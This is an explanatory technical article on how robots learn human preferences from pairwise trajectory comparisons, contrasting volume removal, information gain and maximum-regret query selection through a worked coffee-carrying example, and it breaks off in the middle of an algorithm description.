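# Maximum-regret query selection in preference-based robot reward learning

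## Learning a reward from comparisons, and two earlier ways to choose them

Preference-based reward learning methods teach a robot what a person wants it to do. The robot shows the person two possible motions, the person says which is better, and a learning algorithm uses the answer to refine an estimate of the person's preferences. After a number of answers, the robot plans its own motion to fit the estimate. In the active version, the algorithm also chooses which two motions to show. Maximum-regret query selection is a rule that picks the pair for which mistaking one plausible set of preferences for another would worsen the robot's motion the most. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) proposed it in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* as an alternative to two existing rules, volume removal and information gain. All three rules work in the same learning loop but score candidate questions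 differently.

Comparisons are useful where demonstrations and numerical ratings fail. Few people can coordinate the seven joints of a robot arm well enough to demonstrate a good motion. Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), adds that how people drive may differ from how they want a car to drive. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people preferred an autonomous car to be more timid than their own demonstrations. For numerical ratings, Stanford ILIAD's account of its own work, *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), gives the example of scoring a robot's grasp from 0 to 10. Hardly anyone could do this precisely, but it is much easier to say which of two grasps looked better.

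### The learning loop

A robot arm might have to carry a mug of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a seated person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a task of this kind in *Asking Smarter Questions*. A trajectory $\xi$ is one complete motion of the arm, and features are measured properties of a trajectory. In the coffee task, the relevant features are the distance to the laptop, the distance to the person, the height above the table and how upright the cup stays. Summing each feature over the moments of the motion gives the trajectory's feature vector $\Phi(\xi)$.

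The person's preferences enter as a vector of weights $w$, one number per feature, and the reward of a trajectory is the weighted sum

$$R_w(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi) = w_1\Phi_1(\xi) + \dots + w_d\Phi_d(\xi).$$

Someone who worries about the laptop has a large weight on the distance to it, and someone who dislikes a moving arm near their face has a large weight on the distance to the person. The robot can compute the features of any trajectory but does not have the weights. A reward hypothesis is one weight vector that the person might have. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change the ranking of trajectories, so most authors restrict $w$ to vectors of length at most 1. Wilde and colleagues write the same sum as a cost, where lower is better.

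A linear reward can represent complex preferences because a feature can be any function of the trajectory, including the output of a neural network. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Kochenderfer and Sadigh, 2020) instead replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of an unknown function. A linear reward is limited mainly by its list of features. If the person cares about motor noise and no feature measures it, the robot can't learn about it from any number of comparisons.

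A planner finds the best trajectory for given weights, but how reliably it does so depends on the task. For a mobile robot that moves along a lattice of possible positions, Wilde and colleagues could always compute the best trajectory in polynomial time. For a simulated car with continuous controls, they used a general-purpose numerical optimiser, which sometimes returned a poor trajectory. They therefore sampled trajectories beforehand and used one of those whenever it beat the optimiser's result.

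The robot starts with a probability distribution over reward hypotheses, often a uniform one, though Merker and colleagues build theirs from earlier demonstrations. An acquisition criterion scores every candidate query, which is a pair of trajectories. The robot shows the person the highest-scoring pair, updates the distribution from the answer, and selects the next query the same way. After the last answer, the planner computes a trajectory for the learned weights, which Wilde and colleagues set to the distribution's mean.

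Volume removal, information gain and maximum regret all choose the best single query each time, looking only one question ahead. Ideally the robot would plan a whole sequence of queries in advance, with later ones depending on earlier answers, but that problem is NP-hard, so in practice only small cases can be solved exactly.

### From an answer to a posterior

People make mistakes, so the robot needs a response model: the assumed probability of each answer, given the person's weights. Most of this literature uses a logistic model, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. For a query $Q$ with trajectories A and B, let $\psi = \Phi(\xi_A) - \Phi(\xi_B)$ be the difference between their features. Then

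$$P(\text{A} \mid Q, w) = \frac{e^{R_w(\xi_A)}}{e^{R_w(\xi_A)} + e^{R_w(\xi_B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w\cdot\psi}}.$$

If A and B have the same reward, the person chooses each with probability one half. As the gap in reward grows, the probability of choosing the better trajectory approaches one. Merker and colleagues multiply the features by an extra coefficient that sets how reliably the person chooses the better trajectory. Without this coefficient, the length of the weight vector determines that reliability, since longer vectors produce larger gaps in reward.

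A simpler model assumes that the person names the truly better trajectory with a fixed probability $p$, above one half, however close the two are. It goes back to Wilde, Kulić and Smith's *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019), a study of how people could specify robot paths in shared industrial facilities, and they used it again for maximum regret. With $p = 1$ the person never errs, and each answer eliminates every hypothesis that disagrees with it. A smaller $p$ allows for people who hesitate between similar options or care about something that the features leave out. The model is crude, because hesitation does depend on how similar the options are. Wilde and colleagues tested it under this mismatch in their 2020 simulations, where the simulated people answered according to the logistic model while the robot updated its distribution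 as if they were right 85% of the time.

Given a response model, Bayes' rule does the rest. If $b(w)$ is the probability of hypothesis $w$ before the answer $q$, the posterior is

$$b'(w) \propto P(q \mid Q, w)\, b(w).$$

After the person answers, the robot multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

No simple formula describes the posterior after several answers, so programs store it as a set of sampled weight vectors. Sadigh draws a new set after every answer with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits weight vectors in proportion to their posterior probability. Wilde and colleagues draw one set at the start, uniformly within the allowed range, and update the probability of each member after every answer. Under the fixed-$p$ model, these probabilities are easy to compute because after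 $k$ answers, a weight vector that agrees with $a$ of them has a probability proportional to $p^a(1-p)^{k-a}$.

A small example shows how the response models differ. Suppose the coffee task has only two features, the clearances from the person and from the laptop, in units of 10 cm. Trajectory A passes 60 cm from the person and 40 cm from the laptop, and trajectory B does the reverse, so $\psi = (2, -2)$. Suppose also that four hypotheses are equally probable at the start and the person answers "A".

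| Weights (person, laptop) | Reward of A minus reward of B | Logistic probability of "A" | Posterior, logistic | Posterior, fixed $p = 0.85$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.425 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.425 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| (0, 1) | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.075 |

Under the logistic model, the answer is strong evidence against caring only about the laptop and weak evidence against caring slightly more about the laptop than about the person. Under the fixed-$p$ model, it counts equally against both, because the likelihood depends only on which side of the line a hypothesis falls on.

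The table also shows how little each comparison reveals. An answer with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve a set of equally probable hypotheses. Ten correct answers to perfectly chosen questions can therefore single out one hypothesis among at most 1,024. Errors lower this limit, and a person who is right 85% of the time supplies at most 0.39 bits per answer. In Sadigh's simulated driving task, which had only five features, the posterior had settled close to the true weights after 200 questions. Few users would answer that many, and Wilde and colleagues limited their simulated users to ten. With so few questions, it matters a great deal which ones are asked.

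### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose queries by the volume of weight space that an answer would be expected to rule out. "Volume" here means the total probability left over after the multiplication in Bayes' rule and before the rescaling. Before the answer the total is 1. After answer $q$ it is

$$P(q \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[P(q \mid Q, w)\big],$$

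the probability that the robot gave to that answer in advance, averaged over all its hypotheses. The answer has removed the difference, $1 - P(q \mid Q)$. A surprising answer removes a lot of volume and a predictable one removes little. Since the robot must choose its query before hearing the answer, it maximises the expected removal, which for two trajectories is

$$\mathrm{VR}(Q) = \sum_{q} P(q \mid Q)\,\big(1 - P(q \mid Q)\big) = 2\,P(\text{A} \mid Q)\,P(\text{B} \mid Q).$$

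The original paper's criterion looks a little different. It maximises the smaller of the two possible removals,

$$\max_{Q}\; \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(\text{A}\mid Q,w)],\; \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(\text{B}\mid Q,w)]\big\},$$

and is thus a guarantee against the less helpful answer. Sadigh shows that both versions select the same query. The two answer probabilities add up to 1, so the smaller of them and their product both peak when each equals one half. Either way, the best query is the one whose answer the robot finds hardest to predict.

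When the hypotheses are sampled, the expectation becomes an average, which is a differentiable function of the controls that generate the two trajectories. A numerical optimiser can therefore construct a pair of trajectories from scratch, along with the scene in which they take place. Sadigh compared this procedure with two baselines in the driving simulation. The first drew a random scene and two weight vectors from the current distribution, then showed the best trajectory for each vector. The second searched a fixed list of sampled queries for the one that would remove the most volume. Volume removal with optimised queries improved alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, significantly faster than either baseline.

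The procedure was slow. Stanford ILIAD took an average of 79 to 189 seconds to generate one query, depending on the simulated task. To speed this up, the lab generated queries in batches of ten, which cut the time to between four and six seconds per query but made each query somewhat less informative.

Volume removal also has a theoretical guarantee. Ignoring sampling and optimisation errors, the greedy procedure removes at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the volume that the best adaptive strategy could remove, provided that it asks $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ times as many questions. With three times as many questions, for example, it removes at least about 95% of that volume. The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it covers only the volume removed, which is different from how much is learned.

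*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with an extreme case in which the robot shows the same trajectory twice. The feature difference $\psi$ is then zero, so the logistic model gives each answer a probability of one half under every hypothesis. The average over hypotheses is also one half, and the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$. This is the highest score any pair can reach, even though the question is meaningless, because the product of two probabilities that add up to 1 cannot exceed one quarter. The person's answer removes half of the volume, but it removes the same share from every hypothesis, so rescaling restores the original distribution.

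The flaw comes from combining this score with the logistic model. To speed up sampling, Sadigh had replaced the logistic function in the update with $\min(1, e^{I w\cdot\psi})$, where $I$ is $+1$ for the answer "A" and $-1$ for "B". This function down-weights only the hypotheses that disagree with the answer. If the removed volume is computed with it, two identical trajectories remove nothing and score zero.

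Programs that used the logistic form rarely showed people identical trajectories either. The score has many local peaks, and an optimiser usually stops at one of them, where the pairs tend to differ in some useful way. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal works in practice because the optimisation is imperfect. A better optimiser could therefore make the questions worse.

Nearly identical pairs cause more trouble in practice. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot that fetches plates and whose user is equally likely to prefer any speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. Splitting this range in the middle removes the most volume, so the robot asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better. The answer would eliminate half of the hypotheses if the user could feel the difference, but a real user will guess.

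### Information gain

To repair both faults, Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the query whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the weights the most. The idea is much older than its use in robotics. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) traces it to Lindley's work on the design of experiments in 1956 and to MacKay's on data selection in 1992. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy, $H$. For a question with two answers, of probability $P$ and $1-P$, it is

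$$h(P) = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P),$$

which equals one bit when the answers are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. Information gain is the entropy of the weights now, minus the entropy expected after the answer:

$$\mathrm{IG}(Q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[H(w \mid q, Q)\big].$$

Many papers call the same quantity the mutual information between the answer and the weights. Being mutual, it can also be computed from the other side, starting from the answer. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) credits this form to Houlsby and colleagues in 2011:

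$$\mathrm{IG}(Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(q \mid w, Q)\big].$$

The term $H(q \mid Q)$ is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. It is largest when the two answers are equally likely, which is all that volume removal selects for. The next term is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, averaged over the hypotheses, so it measures how unsure the person is expected to be when answering. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from the robot not knowing the weights, which is the only part an answer can reduce.

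A pair of identical trajectories now ranks last. The robot cannot predict which one the person will choose, which adds one bit to the score, but the person can only choose at random, which subtracts that bit. The resulting score of zero is the lowest possible because mutual information is never negative.

The four hypotheses from the coffee example show what happens between the extremes. The table below adds a third pair of trajectories. One passes 110 cm from the person and 10 cm from the laptop, and the other does the reverse. All entropies are in bits and come from the logistic model, with the hypotheses equally probable.

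| Query | Volume removal score | Uncertainty about the answer | Person's expected uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same trajectory twice | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 60 cm and 40 cm, or the reverse | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 110 cm and 10 cm, or the reverse | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Volume removal scores these queries equally. Information gain ranks the starkest choice highest, because the person has a clearer favourite there under each of the four hypotheses. A confident answer is better evidence about the weights than a guess, so the criterion favours easy questions without a separate term for easiness. When Bıyık and colleagues tried both criteria with people and a real robot arm, the participants also reported that the questions selected by information gain were easier.

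Whether information gain favors easy questions depends on the response model. Under the fixed-$p$ model, the person is equally unsure about every pair, with 0.61 bits of uncertainty when $p$ is 0.85. The subtracted term is then the same for all queries, so information gain ranks them only by how unpredictable the answer is, as volume removal does. Its advantage over volume removal therefore depends on assuming that similar options are harder to judge. This assumption is reasonable, but the questions the model predicts are easy may not be the ones people find easy.

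In computation the two criteria cost about the same. With $M$ hypotheses sampled from the current distribution, information gain is approximately

$$\mathrm{IG}(Q) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{q}\sum_{w} P(q\mid Q,w)\,\log_2\frac{M\,P(q\mid Q,w)}{\sum_{w'}P(q\mid Q,w')},$$

and like the volume removal score it needs only the response probabilities of the samples. Because the result is in bits, it can also tell the robot when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each query's score, for instance for the time it takes to answer, and end the questioning once even the best remaining query scores below zero.

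In their 2019 paper, Bıyık and colleagues claimed a theoretical guarantee for information gain like the one for volume removal, but they withdrew it in the longer journal article. They explain there that information gain lacks adaptive submodularity, the form of diminishing returns that such proofs rely on when each question depends on earlier answers. They add that the theorem about volume removal guarantees little about learning, because it measures volume before the rescaling. Neither criterion therefore has a useful guarantee about how quickly the robot learns what the person wants, and the evidence for both comes from experiments.

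Information gain has since become the usual choice. *APReL* (2021), a software library for preference-based reward learning, treats volume removal as an ill-posed optimisation problem that later criteria improved on. *CRED* (2026) mentions regret among the available objectives but uses information gain because it directly measures the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. Information gain also works with nonlinear rewards. In the experiments of *Subspace Inference*, where neural networks represented the reward, it performed best overall, ahead of a rule based on disagreement between reward models and one based only on the entropy of the answer. Merker and colleagues (October 2026) still combine a linear reward, logistic answers, a sampled posterior and information gain.

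### Uncertainty about weights and uncertainty about behaviour

Volume removal and information gain are both computed from the hypotheses, their probabilities and the predicted answers, without using the planner to find the trajectory that the robot would carry out once the questions are over. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, object that this leads to asking about the wrong things, because information gain treats uncertainty about a weight that matters for only a handful of trajectories like uncertainty about any other weight. Wilde and colleagues had made a similar objection four years earlier, that an answer can rule out many weight vectors whose best trajectories are all very similar, in which case the robot has learned little about how to move.

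In the coffee example, suppose clutter on the table leaves only one gap the arm can pass through. The planner then returns nearly the same trajectory for all four hypotheses. The 110 cm question, asked in an uncluttered simulation, still scores 0.74 bits, but the mug travels through the same gap whatever the person answers.

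## Regret between two reward hypotheses

Suppose the clutter on the coffee table leaves three gaps for the arm. The trajectories through these gaps have the features (9, 2), (7, 7) and (2, 9), where the first number is the clearance from the person and the second is the clearance from the laptop, in units of 10 cm. The middle trajectory beats the one near the laptop when $7w_1 + 7w_2 > 9w_1 + 2w_2$, or when the laptop's weight is more than 0.4 times the person's. It beats the one near the person when the laptop's weight is less than 2.5 times the person's. Everyone whose weights fall between these limits should get the middle trajectory, including people with the weights (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). A question that distinguishes between those two hypotheses therefore wouldn't improve the robot's choice of trajectory at this table.

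The reward of a given trajectory changes smoothly with the weights, but the planner switches trajectories only when another one has a higher reward. Continuous motion can behave similarly. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) describes a robot going round an obstacle. Many different weights lead to the tightest feasible path on one side, and the planner changes sides only once the weight on path length is high enough.

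Some weights also make no difference because the plausible plans treat the corresponding feature the same way. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that gathers food for a person and has time for only four steps. Both of its plausible plans pick up the cherry and leave the pear, so it needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

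### Equivalence regions

In 2019 Wilde and colleagues called the set of all weights that share a best path an equivalence region. Their users drew rules on a map of an industrial facility, such as speed limits and areas to avoid, and the hidden weights expressed how much travel time each rule was worth. The map was a graph, so the weight space split into a finite number of regions. The robot kept a probability for each region and chose queries much as volume removal does, except that it summed over regions instead of integrating over volume.

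The region-based rule and volume removal can choose different queries because regions differ greatly in size. In 180 simulated trials of up to 30 questions, the region-based rule converged on the right path 70% of the time, compared with 40% for volume removal.

Counting the regions is #P-hard, so no efficient exact method is known, and Wilde and colleagues worked with a sample of them. Each answer divides the weight space along a flat boundary. If the boundary cuts through a region, some of the weights inside agree with the answer and others disagree, so the response model gives both answers a probability of one half and the answer reveals nothing about that region. Learning was slow when most of the boundaries cut through the region that contained the true weights. In 2020 Wilde and colleagues gave a similar reason for dropping the method, which was that in some problems any query updates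 only a few regions.

Counting regions also captures only whether two best trajectories are identical. In a continuous space, two hypotheses may lead to paths a millimetre apart, and the count treats them the same as paths on opposite sides of the table. The 2019 paper left continuous spaces to future work and suggested using a notion of path similarity. Regret, which the 2020 paper introduced into query selection, measures how much the difference between two paths matters to the person.

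A driving example in the 2020 paper shows why such a measure is useful. Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated car on a three-lane road with one other vehicle, and compared each with a user's weights in two ways. The weight error is (1 − alignment)/2, so it runs from 0 for weights in the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. The path error is the extra cost of the planned path under the user's true weights, as a fraction of the lowest possible cost. The weight errors were spread evenly over their range, but the path errors took nearly discrete values, even though the car's controls were continuous.

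Some of this clustering may come from the numerical optimiser, which can stop at the same local optimum for many weights. However, *Regret-based Sampling of Pareto Fronts for Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems* (Botros, Wilde and colleagues) reports similar clustering with a nearly exact planner. The simulated vehicle had a limited turning radius and had to trade path length against discomfort. Evenly spaced weights produced several almost identical trajectories and left a large gap in the range of possible trade-offs.

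### Regret as a ratio and as a difference

Let $\xi_A$ be the best trajectory for the weights $w_A$, with features $\phi_A$, and define $\xi_B$ and $\phi_B$ in the same way for $w_B$. The regret of hypothesis A judged by B is what a person with the weights $w_B$ loses if the robot uses $\xi_A$. In 2020 Wilde and colleagues defined it as a ratio of costs:

$$r(w_A, w_B) = \frac{c(\xi_A, w_B)}{c(\xi_B, w_B)}.$$

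A value of 1.2 means that the person bears 20% more cost than necessary. Subtracting 1 gives the path error. Their driving simulations used rewards instead of costs, so there they changed the definition to

$$r(w_A, w_B) = 1 - \frac{R_{w_B}(\xi_A)}{R_{w_B}(\xi_B)},$$

which is zero when nothing is lost.

The reward form gives misleading values when the best reward is close to zero. If the best trajectory earns 0.01 and the alternative earns −0.5, the regret is $1 - (-0.5/0.01) = 51$. If the best earns 10 and the alternative 5, the regret is only 0.5. A loss of 0.51 therefore produces about a hundred times as much regret as a loss of 5. The ratio is undefined when the best reward is zero, and its meaning reverses when the best reward is negative. With a best reward of −1 and an alternative of −2, the regret is −1, as if the worse trajectory were an improvement. Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that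 the ratio has to be inverted for negative rewards, and that rewards of mixed sign need normalising first.

The underlying problem is that the ratio depends on the reward's zero point, which comparisons can't determine. Suppose the robot measured each clearance as the excess over 50 cm. Under any given weights, this would lower every trajectory's reward by the same amount. The person would answer every question as before, but the ratios would change.

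Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, a study of people answering with a slider, defined regret as a difference instead:

$$r(w_A, w_B) = w_B\cdot\phi_B - w_B\cdot\phi_A.$$

For the two pairs above it gives 0.51 and 5, and a shift of the zero point cancels out.

Unlike the ratio, the difference grows with the length of the weight vector. Multiplying $w_B$ by ten multiplies the regret by ten, although the person's ranking of trajectories stays the same. Without a limit on length, a search for large regrets would find long vectors. The weights therefore need normalising. Botros and colleagues use non-negative weights that sum to 1, and another common choice is to give every vector a length of 1.

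The choice of convention can affect which mistakes count as serious. In the coffee example, a person with the weights (0.8, 0.6) loses 9.8 − 8.4 = 1.4 if the arm passes near the laptop instead of taking the middle gap. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 reduces the loss to 1.0. The weights (1, 0) satisfy both conventions, so the loss from taking the middle gap instead of passing near the laptop is 2.0 under both. In the logistic response model, normalising the weights also fixes how reliable the person is assumed to be, unless a separate coefficient sets this.

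### Symmetric regret

Regret depends on which hypothesis is true. If the true weights are (1, 0) and the robot plans for (0.8, 0.6), the person loses 2.0, while the opposite mistake costs 1.4. Since the robot does not know which hypothesis is right, the maximum-regret criterion starts from the sum of both losses, the symmetric regret. For the difference form, the sum simplifies:

$$
\begin{aligned}
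S(A,B) &= (w_B\cdot\phi_B - w_B\cdot\phi_A) + (w_A\cdot\phi_A - w_A\cdot\phi_B)\\
&= w_A\cdot(\phi_A-\phi_B) - w_B\cdot(\phi_A-\phi_B)\\
&= (w_A - w_B)\cdot(\phi_A - \phi_B).
\end{aligned}
$$

Symmetric regret is the dot product of the difference between the two hypotheses' weights and the difference between their best trajectories' features. A feature contributes only if the hypotheses disagree about its weight and the trajectories differ in its value. In the food example, the cherry contributes nothing, however uncertain the robot is about the person's taste for cherries, because both plans collect it. With costs instead of rewards, one of the two differences changes sign. The ratio form can't be written this way because its terms have different denominators.

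The first line of the derivation shows why the sum is never negative. $\xi_B$ is the best trajectory for $w_B$, so $w_B\cdot\phi_B$ is at least as large as $w_B\cdot\phi_A$, and the same holds with A and B swapped. If both hypotheses share a best trajectory, then $\phi_A = \phi_B$ and the symmetric regret is zero, however far apart the weights are. It is also zero if the trajectories differ but have equal reward under each hypothesis. The argument assumes that the planner finds the best trajectory, and a planner that sometimes fails can produce negative regrets. Botros and colleagues avoid this by keeping a table of all trajectories found so far and picking the best entry for each weight vector.

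The table below applies the difference form to the coffee example. The remaining pairs mirror the ones shown.

| Weights A | Weights B | Alignment | Loss if A is true | Loss if B is true | Symmetric regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 |

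Each loss is also the difference in reward that a person with those weights would see between the two trajectories. If the robot showed both trajectories to two people, one with each set of weights, they would give opposite answers or at worst be indifferent. Ellis and colleagues say that such a query implicitly makes the person choose between the two reward functions.

Botros and colleagues show the same thing geometrically for costs. In terms of reward, the best attainable reward plotted against the weights forms a surface. Within one equivalence region a single trajectory is best, so the surface is a plane there, and it bends where another trajectory takes over. If the robot used $\xi_A$ for everyone, the rewards would lie on the plane of A's region, extended in all directions. Regret is the gap between this extended plane and the true surface. It is zero throughout A's region and never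 shrinks as the true weights move away from the region in a straight line. If the true weights are fixed and the estimate moves instead, regret stays constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries.

### Alignment and path error as measures of success

Those jumps make alignment a poor guide to behaviour. If a person's true weights are (0.8, 0.6), the estimate (0.94, 0.34) has an alignment of 0.96, but it falls just outside the region of the middle trajectory, so the arm passes near the laptop and loses 14% of the available reward. The estimate (0.4, 0.92) loses no reward, even though its alignment is only 0.87.

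In a simulated driving experiment by Wilde and colleagues in 2021, weights learned from slider answers to maximum-regret queries had an average alignment of about 0.75 after 20 questions, but the trajectories planned from them earned essentially all of the available reward.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora tested how alignment relates to relative reward without any learning. They drew sets of 100 random weight vectors for three tasks: a vehicle with a limited turning radius, the simulated car, and a robot arm serving drinks. They used some of the vectors as true weights and all of them as estimates, then correlated alignment with relative reward for each combination of user and scenario. The average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.45 in all three tasks, but single cases ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. In some scenarios, nearly any reasonable estimate gave close to full reward. In others, estimates with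 an alignment of about 0.95 gave less than a quarter of the full reward, on a scale normalised for each case.

They also prove that, for any alignment short of 1, the loss of reward can be arbitrarily large. This sounds worse than it is for most robots. If both weight vectors have length 1 and alignment $\alpha$, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2-2\alpha}$. The identity for symmetric regret then gives

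$$\text{loss} \le S(A,B) \le \sqrt{2-2\alpha}\;D,$$

where $D$ is the largest distance between the features of any two trajectories. An alignment of 0.98 thus limits the loss to a fifth of $D$. For normalised weights, the loss can be unbounded only if the features are too. The bound is still a weak guarantee, since a fifth of $D$ may be a large part of what the best trajectory earns.

Alignment has the advantage of not depending on the scenario. Weights with an alignment of 1 give the best trajectory in every scenario with the same features. Path error and relative reward describe what the person would experience, but only in the scenario for which the planner computed the trajectory. Computing any of the three measures requires the true weights, which are available only in simulation. With real people, Wilde and colleagues checked how well the learned model predicted answers to further questions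 and asked participants to rate the final trajectory.

The right measure also depends on how the reward will be used. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders measures by strictness, from matching only the best action to matching the whole reward function. Regret is near the least strict end, so it is enough for a robot that has to carry out one good trajectory, but not for one that must compare two mediocre trajectories when the best is unavailable.

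### Whether a low error carries over to new scenarios

A robot usually learns in one scenario and works in others. In 2020 Wilde and colleagues tested whether weight error or path error in training better predicts performance in a new scenario. They used one traffic situation for training and made five test situations by moving the other car's starting position. They drew 40 random users and 200 estimates of each user's weights, and computed the path error of every estimate in training and in the tests. Weight error is the same in every scenario, so it could serve only as a predictor of path error in the tests.

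The path error in training had a correlation of 0.92 with the path error in the tests, while the weight error had a correlation of 0.28. In a linear fit, the training path error accounts for about 85% of the variation in the test path error, and the weight error accounts for about 8%. Test errors were zero when the weight error was below 0.01, but varied widely when it was higher. In a harder version of the task, with extra features such as acceleration and distance travelled, the correlations were 0.80 for the path error and 0.27 for the weight error.

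For a mobile robot crossing a mapped area, neither the path error nor the weight error correlated with the test error. The scenarios differed in their start and goal points, and 18 of the 19 features measured how far the path ran through particular areas the user had marked. A route through one part of the map depends on the weights of the areas nearby, so a low path error there gives no information about areas that only another route would cross. The weight error covers all the areas, but most of them are probably irrelevant to any one route. In the driving task, by contrast, features such as speed and lane keeping matter wherever the other car starts.

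The later study by Wilde and Alonso-Mora makes the result for path error look less general. They compared relative reward in training with relative reward in other scenarios and found average correlations of 0.44 for the vehicle with a limited turning radius, 0.48 for the simulated car and 0.80 for the drinks robot. The car's figure is about half the 0.92 reported in 2020. Differences in method may explain part of the gap, because the later study computed a separate correlation for each user and scenario and drew only positive weights. Some of its driving scenarios were also so easy that almost every estimate did well, which weakens a linear correlation. The car's rank correlation was higher, at 0.76, so the order of the estimates carried over to other scenarios better than the size of their losses.

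Which estimate has the lower regret can also change between scenarios. In an example from the same paper, a user weights path length and smoothness equally, (0.5, 0.5), and the two estimates are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Both have an alignment of 0.98. Their regrets, measured as differences, are 0.08 and 0.52 on the way to one goal, and 0.17 and 0 on the way to another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that in the worst case, a good relative reward in training guarantees nothing about the relative reward in other scenarios. The coffee table with a single gap is an extreme case because every estimate earns full reward there, so the robot may still have the wrong weights for the next table.

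To address this, they suggest evaluating on several test scenarios, perhaps deliberately choosing the hardest ones. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) follows the first part of this advice and judges learned rewards by the behaviour they produce in separate test environments.

A more theoretical approach is to define a distance between reward functions that tracks regret. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that a plain distance fails because of scale. A reward function and a large multiple of it rank all behaviour identically but are far apart, while a tiny reward function and its negative rank all behaviour in opposite orders but are close together. Skalse and colleagues therefore remove the parts of a reward function that cannot affect how it ranks behaviour, rescale the rest, and then measure the distance. They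 prove that this distance gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. The distance depends on how the environment responds to the robot's actions, so two reward functions that are close in one environment may not be close in another.

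## Choosing the pair of trajectories with the largest regret

Wilde and colleagues use symmetric regret to choose questions. They look for two hypotheses that both fit the person's answers so far, with the largest possible symmetric regret between them. The robot plans the best trajectory for each hypothesis and shows the person both. The person's choice counts as evidence against the hypothesis behind the rejected trajectory. The 2020 paper calls this min-max regret learning, because asking about the worst remaining mistake is a greedy way to reduce it. This notion of regret comes from research on robust shortest paths, where a planner must commit to a route before the exact edge weights are known.

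### When the person never errs

Suppose first that every answer is correct. Each weight $w_i$ has a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$, so the possible weight vectors fill a box with one dimension per feature. If the person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, the true weights must satisfy $w\cdot(\phi_A-\phi_B)\ge 0$. This inequality slices the box along a flat boundary and discards everything on one side. After $k$ answers, the weights that remain form the feasible set

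$$\mathcal{F}_k = \{\,w : l_i \le w_i \le u_i,\;\; w\cdot(\phi_{A_j}-\phi_{B_j}) \ge 0 \text{ for } j = 1,\dots,k\,\},$$

where $A_j$ is the trajectory that the person preferred in answer $j$. The next query consists of the best trajectories for the two weight vectors that solve

$$\max_{w_A,\,w_B\,\in\,\mathcal{F}_k}\; r(w_A,w_B)+r(w_B,w_A).$$

The person's answer eliminates one of these two hypotheses, unless the one whose trajectory the person rejected gives both trajectories the same reward. Another pair with almost as much regret may remain, so the largest regret may not fall quickly. Once it reaches zero, the robot can stop asking questions, because the best trajectory under any remaining hypothesis is also best under the true weights, even if the feasible set is still large.

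The maximisation is hard. In the difference form, its objective is $(w_A-w_B)\cdot(\phi_A-\phi_B)$, and both factors are unknown because the trajectories depend on the weights. The objective is linear in either the weights or the features when the other is fixed, so this is a bilinear programme. It is also non-convex, so it can have many local maxima, and a local optimiser may stop at any of them.

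Fixing one of the hypotheses leaves an easier but still impractical problem, which is to find the true weights that would give one trajectory the largest regret. Botros and colleagues proved that regret, measured as a difference, is a convex function of the true weights. Over a region with flat sides, it therefore has its largest value at a corner, so checking the corners would be enough. But with 19 features, as in one of the mobile-robot tasks, the box of possible weights has $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ corners before the person has answered anything, and each corner needs its own planned trajectory. Wilde and colleagues therefore sample weight vectors and search only among those.

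### When the person sometimes errs

If people make mistakes, no answer rules a hypothesis out completely, so there is no feasible set. The posterior takes its place, and the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a finite set of weight vectors uniformly from the box and give them equal probabilities.
2. Plan the best trajectory for each vector.
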